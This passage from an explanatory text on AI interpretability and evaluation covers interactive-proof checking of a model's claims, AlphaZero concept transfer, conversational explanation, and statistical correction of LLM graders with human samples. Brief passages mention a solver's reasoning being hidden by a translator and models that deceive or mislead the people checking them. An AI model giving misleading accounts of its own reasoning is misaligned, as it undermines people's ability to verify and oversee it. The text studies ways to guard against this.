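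They did not test the translations on people. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured, but the apartment experiments showed that a tidy appearance does not guarantee that people benefit. Repeating the 45-second test with both the solver's original solutions and the translated ones would show whether the translations help people.

A translation can also hide how the solver worked. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" when it keeps the final answer, which is a weaker requirement than matching what the model computed. If the solver reached 45 by a lucky guess, the translator could supply a sound argument for 45. This wouldn't matter to someone who only needs the father's age, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to trust the solver with the next problem.

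### Relying on an answer without fully understanding it

Some answers will be too long or difficult for a person to follow, however clearly a model writes them. Computer scientists study a similar situation in interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that carries out every check perfectly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

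In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first writes her own list of requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She can rely on the claim, without seeing inside the model or following how it built the schedule, under these conditions:

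- The claim and the records stay the same throughout the review.
- Each check has a known maximum chance, *q*, of passing a false claim, whatever the model replies. If there are 20 requirements and at least one is broken, a random draw finds a broken one at least 1 time in 20, so *q* is 0.95.
- She carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, *c*, however the model words its reply.
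- She decides in advance how much evidence she needs, and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails.

The chance that a false claim passes a single check is then at most:

1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

She multiplies these limits together as checks succeed and accepts the claim when the product falls to the risk she is willing to take, such as 5 percent. The guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to her questions. She can ask for explanations to decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence. She can also follow up her suspicions, but she has to include some random checks to keep the guarantee.

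The conditions are demanding. With 20 requirements and *c* at 0.98, each check passes a false claim up to 95.1 percent of the time. The organiser therefore needs 60 successful checks to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 percent, although 20 checks would be enough to go through the whole list once. A schedule with no conflicts might also fail, because one failed check can end the review. Even if the model always answers well, the theory guarantees only a 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent, chance that she accepts a good schedule.

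The method works much better when a single check catches many kinds of error. A person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both the original tables and the claimed product by the same random list of zeros and ones, then comparing the results. This takes far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with one full multiplication for the same total effort. They wanted to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones.

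| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random checks met both targets, but the figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. When Zhang and colleagues assumed the full multiplication was half as hard, it also met both targets.

Nobody has measured *c* for real people doing such reviews. Zhang and colleagues cite discouraging evidence from earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In their own simulations, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the verifier on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models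 but not for others.

### Chess ideas taught to a program and then to grandmasters

A person who can check a model's answer may still not understand what the model has learned. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people some of the ideas behind its play.

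They looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's internal activity in the continuation it preferred with its activity in worse ones, and looked for a direction, *v*, that separated them:

*v* · (activity in the preferred continuation) ≥ *v* · (activity in the worse one), at every step

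The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They called each such direction a concept and collected positions that fitted it.

The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it to copy the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its play of the concept much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts as useless for teaching. A second filter kept only concepts that patterns in AlphaZero's games described better than patterns in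 human games did. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

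| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). One concept combined small improvements in piece placement with preparation for a later sacrifice. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it, and in two of four afterwards.

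Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The gain would still be more than twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

The cause of the gain is less certain, because no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, as the student program had. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves, although they think players of this strength already do so. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. But the scoring may have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that players often mentioned AlphaZero's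 move in their comments and then chose another.

The experiment also can't show whether the student program's test predicts what people can learn, since the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed it. To find out, researchers would have to teach them some rejected concepts as well. If the grandmasters learned those equally well, the test would have saved them no time. The 2023 version warns that teaching a program may be inherently different from teaching a person.

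### Explanation by conversation

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try out alternatives against it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should teach people about itself through conversation. The model would keep track of what a person knows and misunderstands, and clarify things without waiting for questions. In one imagined example, a chess tutor finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. The tutor sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability and uses a new word for an idea that has no human name.

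Kim and colleagues propose testing simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's judgments. For example, someone who has learned from a conversation that a model prefers flowery answers should be better at predicting which answers it will rate highly. When the model's own judgments are unavailable, researchers have to use practical results, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

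A conversational test is harder to interpret than one with a fixed explanation. Hase and Bansal could show the same explanation to many people and compare their scores. In a conversation, a person's reply changes what the model writes next, which changes the person's next question. Two people therefore get different explanations, and anyone who repeats the conversation already knows part of it. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". If someone learns little, the cause may be the model's teaching, the person's questions or the way the two interacted. Kim and colleagues suggest that simulated users could give quick, cheap feedback during development. But a simulator that asks better questions than people do would also get better explanations, which would make the model look like a more effective teacher than it is.

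Researchers can still measure the method as a whole. They could randomly assign people to talk to the model or read a fixed explanation, then have everyone predict the model's judgments of new examples without its help. A third group could read transcripts of the first group's conversations. If they predicted as well as the people who had the conversations, the benefit would have come from what the model wrote and not from its adapting to each person. The researchers would have to hide the test examples from the model during the conversations so that it couldn't give away the answers. The study would probably need more participants than a test of a fixed explanation, because the conversations would vary as well as the people.

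People can also learn something false from a conversation. Kim and colleagues point out that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that their approach suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a protocol in which the conversation also changes with the person's questions, but checks against fixed records limit what a misleading model can achieve. When a model teaches people about itself, the nearest equivalent is to check what it says against its behaviour on new examples, including cases like the swapped question that exposed GPT-5.2's explanation about the car.

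## How can a small sample of people correct a large machine-run test?

A language model can grade 10,000 features of a network overnight, but its average grade may be too high or too low. A few people can grade enough of the same features to estimate the error in that average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the machine's grades with the people's. The idea is related to a survey-sampling method that uses easily collected information about everyone to make estimates from a small, more laborious survey more precise.

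### The corrected average

The machine judges every item, and people judge a random sample. The estimate is:

corrected average = machine's average over all items + average of (human judgement − machine judgement) over the checked items

If the machine is too generous, the second term is negative and lowers the figure. This works because, on average, the machine overshoots by the same amount on a random sample as it does across all the items. The method treats people's judgements as the right answers, so it can't correct their mistakes.

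The uncertainty has two parts. If the machine judges *N* items and people check *n*:

variance = variance of (human − machine) ÷ *n* + variance of the machine's judgements ÷ *N*

*N* is usually so large that the second part hardly matters. The first part is small when the machine rarely errs, but also when it always errs by the same amount, since a grader that rates everything exactly one point too high is easy to correct. For yes-or-no judgements, each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and a formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, amounts to:

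variance of (human − machine) = share of items they disagree on − (average difference)²

### An example with 10,000 features

Suppose a machine grader calls 78 percent of 10,000 features interpretable. People check 200 of those features, chosen at random, and call 70 percent of them interpretable, while the grader calls 80 percent of the same 200 interpretable. The corrected estimate is 78 + (70 − 80) = 68 percent.

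People and the grader disagree on 40 of the 200 features, or 20 percent, and the average difference is −0.10. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore:

√( (0.20 − 0.10²) ÷ 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 10,000 ) = √(0.00095 + 0.000017) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

Using only the people's 200 answers gives 70 percent, with a standard error of:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) = √0.00105 = 0.032, or 3.2 points

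The machine has added almost nothing. People working alone would have needed only about 17 more judgements to reach the same precision. Now suppose there are only 10 disagreements, all of them features that the grader wrongly accepts. The average difference is then −0.05, and the standard error is:

√( (0.05 − 0.05²) ÷ 200 + 0.000017 ) = √0.000255 = 0.016, or 1.6 points

People alone would need about 820 judgements to match that.

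The machine can also make things worse. With 50 disagreements and the same average difference of −0.10, the standard error rises to 3.5 points, which is more than people have by themselves. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine a weight, *w*:

estimate = people's average on the checked items + *w* × (machine's average over all items − machine's average on the checked items)

A weight of 1 gives the first estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that with the best weight, the result is never less precise than using people alone. In the example with 40 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.55. The estimate becomes 70 + 0.55 × (78 − 80) = 68.9 percent, and the standard error falls to 2.8 points, a modest improvement equivalent to having people judge about 62 more features. Researchers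 have to estimate the best weight from the checked items, and this is unreliable when few items are checked.

An older correction, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, is much less precise here. It uses the grader's accuracy on features that people accept (130 of 140) and on features they reject (30 of 60), and it gives an estimate of 65 percent with a standard error of about 6 points. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples.

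### Choosing the items that people check

The correction is valid only if the checked items are drawn at random from the same collection as the rest. If researchers checked the 200 features that respond most strongly, people and the grader might agree on all of them. The correction would then be zero, and the researchers would report 78 percent with a standard error of only 0.4 points, even though that figure was about ten points too high.

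The grader must also stay fixed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against adjusting the grader's prompt after seeing where it disagreed with people on the checked items. The grader would then agree with people more closely on those items than on the others, so the correction would underestimate its errors. Researchers should use a separate set of items to tune the prompt.

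Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading, because the formula then gives the grader an error rate of zero. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclosing them. For ordinary use, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human judgements per condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human judgements a study needs when a machine also grades the items. If the machine grader's squared correlation with people is 0.7 and it judges 2,000 items, people need to judge 65 of them to match the precision of 200 human judgements alone. However many items the grader judges, people must judge at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 to reach that precision. Researchers can also have people check more of the kinds of items that the grader judges badly, if they weight the answers to compensate.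 In Kim's examples, this reduced the number of human judgements by at most about 13 percent.

### Why high agreement can mislead

The rate of agreement with people, which researchers often report to justify using a grader, can be high even if the grader always gives the same answer, as with the reader who always answered "approve". Correlation is a better guide, because Gao and colleagues show that the share of human judgements a grader can save is roughly the square of its correlation with them. In the example with 40 disagreements, agreement is 80 percent but the correlation is only 0.49, so the grader can save about 24 percent of the human judgements (0.49²).

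*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, compares GPT-5-mini with people as a grader of feature descriptions. GPT-5-mini graded each description by detection on 15 new passages, and the feature's score was the share of predictions it got right. Three people did the same for 30 features, writing their own descriptions and making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time, but the scores correlated at only 0.74. The paper presents both figures as evidence that the model is a suitable substitute for people.

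The match rate and the correlation differ because the first compares individual answers and the second compares feature scores. A match rate of 97.3 percent means that about 12 of 450 answers differed, and one changed answer moves a feature's score by 1/15, or 6.7 points. Scores averaged about 92 percent for most of the autoencoders, or roughly one mistake per feature, so a dozen changed answers can easily reorder 30 features. The person who matched GPT-5-mini most often (97.8 percent) had a correlation of 0.74, while another who matched it slightly less often (97.6 percent) had one of 0.86. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9.

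A grader with a correlation of 0.74 could still roughly halve the number of features that people need to score, because the squared correlation is 0.55. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and not using a grader below 0.2.

High agreement between the grader and people is most misleading when researchers compare two methods using only the grader's answers. Suppose methods A and B each produce 10,000 features, and people find 70 percent of each set interpretable. The grader agrees with people on every feature from A, but it accepts 200 features from B that people reject. It agrees with people on 99 percent of all the features, yet it rates 70 percent of A's features and 72 percent of B's as interpretable. The standard error of that difference is only 0.64 points, so it looks highly significant even though people found no difference between the methods.

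Arawjo found the same problem in simulations. For ratings on a scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no answers, higher agreement reduced the risk, but even with a kappa of 0.81 (agreement adjusted for chance, where 1 is perfect), tests on uncorrected answers could find a nonexistent difference about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the grader's answers no matter how high the agreement is.

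### Deciding whether a model may replace human judges

Sometimes researchers want to stop using human judges altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether that is justified. It compares the model with individual people, since people also disagree with one another:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
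2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they compare how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a machine.
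5. They repeat this for each person and adjust for the number of comparisons. If the model beats at least half of the people, it passes.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the model does better than one judge on 12, worse on 18, and equally well on 70. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.82 and the judge's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's share must be significantly above 0.68, and it is (p ≈ 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it must be significantly above 0.78, and it is not (p ≈ 0.23). The same answers can pass or fail depending on the allowance, so researchers should choose it in advance.

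Calderon and colleagues gave the model a leeway of 0.2 against experts, 0.15 against skilled judges and 0.1 against online workers, because experts cost more. This gives the model the most leeway against the people whose judgement usually matters most, which is hard to defend in medicine. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tested, all now old, passed with some form of prompt. But a model could pass on one part of a task and fail on another. For skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

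The test requires the same people to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human judgements per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than about 10 percent. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models given a standard prompt passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. About 100 items were often enough for the test. On one image dataset with known answers, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

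Both tests depend on the people being good judges. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass when people barely agreed with one another. They therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement, adjusted for chance, is at least 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can rely on a model's judgements once it passes, whereas Arawjo would still correct those judgements. Arawjo's position is safer when the result is an average over thousands of items. A person who is slightly more lenient than her colleagues may be an acceptable judge, but if she alone judged 10,000 features, her leniency would affect every judgement. A model that passes is only shown to be about as good as one such person. Passing does not show whether the model can replace a participant whose own understanding is being tested.

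### A test with two readers

A clinic uses a model that estimates the probability that an arriving patient needs a doctor within an hour. For each patient, it prints a sheet listing the inputs that raised or lowered the score. A triage nurse reads the sheet to decide whether to overrule the score, and an AI agent reads it to book appointments. The clinic has records of 20,000 past patients, including who needed urgent care, and the model misjudged 3,000 of them. The plan below is one way to test whether the sheet makes the model interpretable to the nurse and the agent. The clinic should write the plan down before collecting any data.

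| | Nurse | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Nurses catch more of the model's errors with the sheet than with the score alone | The agent gives fewer urgent patients a late appointment with the sheet than with the score alone |
| Tasks | Accept or overrule the score for 30 patients, 10 of whom the model misjudged; predict the score after one input changes | Book past patients into limited slots and give a reason for each booking; predict the score after one input changes |
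| Comparison groups | Score alone; score and sheet | Score alone; score and sheet |
| Controls | A third group gets the sheet of another patient with a similar score; every nurse first judges 10 patients without the model | The sheet of another patient with a similar score; a simple rule that books patients in order of score |
| Human sample | 32 nurses per group, 96 in all | Clinicians check 200 of the agent's reasons, chosen at random |
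| Failure | The gain in errors caught is not clearly above zero, nurses overrule many more correct scores, or another patient's sheet helps as much | Late appointments do not clearly fall, the simple rule does as well, or another patient's sheet helps as much |

The number of nurses comes from the sample-size formula used earlier. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50 to 65 percent takes about 167 independent answers per group. If each nurse judges ten patients the model misjudged, and answers from the same nurse have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 32 nurses.

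A language model can simulate a nurse's answers for all 3,000 misjudged patients in each group, and the real nurses' answers can correct the model's average. The clinic should still recruit enough nurses for the study to work without the simulated answers, because nobody knows beforehand how closely they will match the real ones. Simulated answers can reduce the uncertainty due to which patients the nurses happened to see, but not the uncertainty due to which nurses took part.

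A program can check the agent's bookings against the records and its predictions by running the triage model, but the clinic needs people to judge whether the agent's reasons are accurate. A grader can mark all 20,000 reasons, and the clinicians' 200 answers can correct the grader's average in the same way as with the features. If the clinic later wants to drop the clinicians, it should first run the alternative annotator test on their judgements with a small allowance.

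The nurses will see a model that is wrong a third of the time, which will probably make them more suspicious than they would be at work. The test can therefore show whether the sheet helps, but not how many errors nurses would catch on an ordinary day. The clinic also has to report how often nurses overrule correct scores, since nurses could catch every error by overruling every score.

The nurses and the agent need separate verdicts, because a good result for the agent can't make up for nurses who miss errors. With 32 nurses per group, the standard error of the gain is about 5.3 points, so the gain has to exceed about 10.5 points to be clearly above zero. If nurses catch 50 percent of the errors without the sheet and 58 percent with it, the claim fails, because the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 18. The test would not have shown that the sheet helps, but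 the clinic could not conclude that it is useless.
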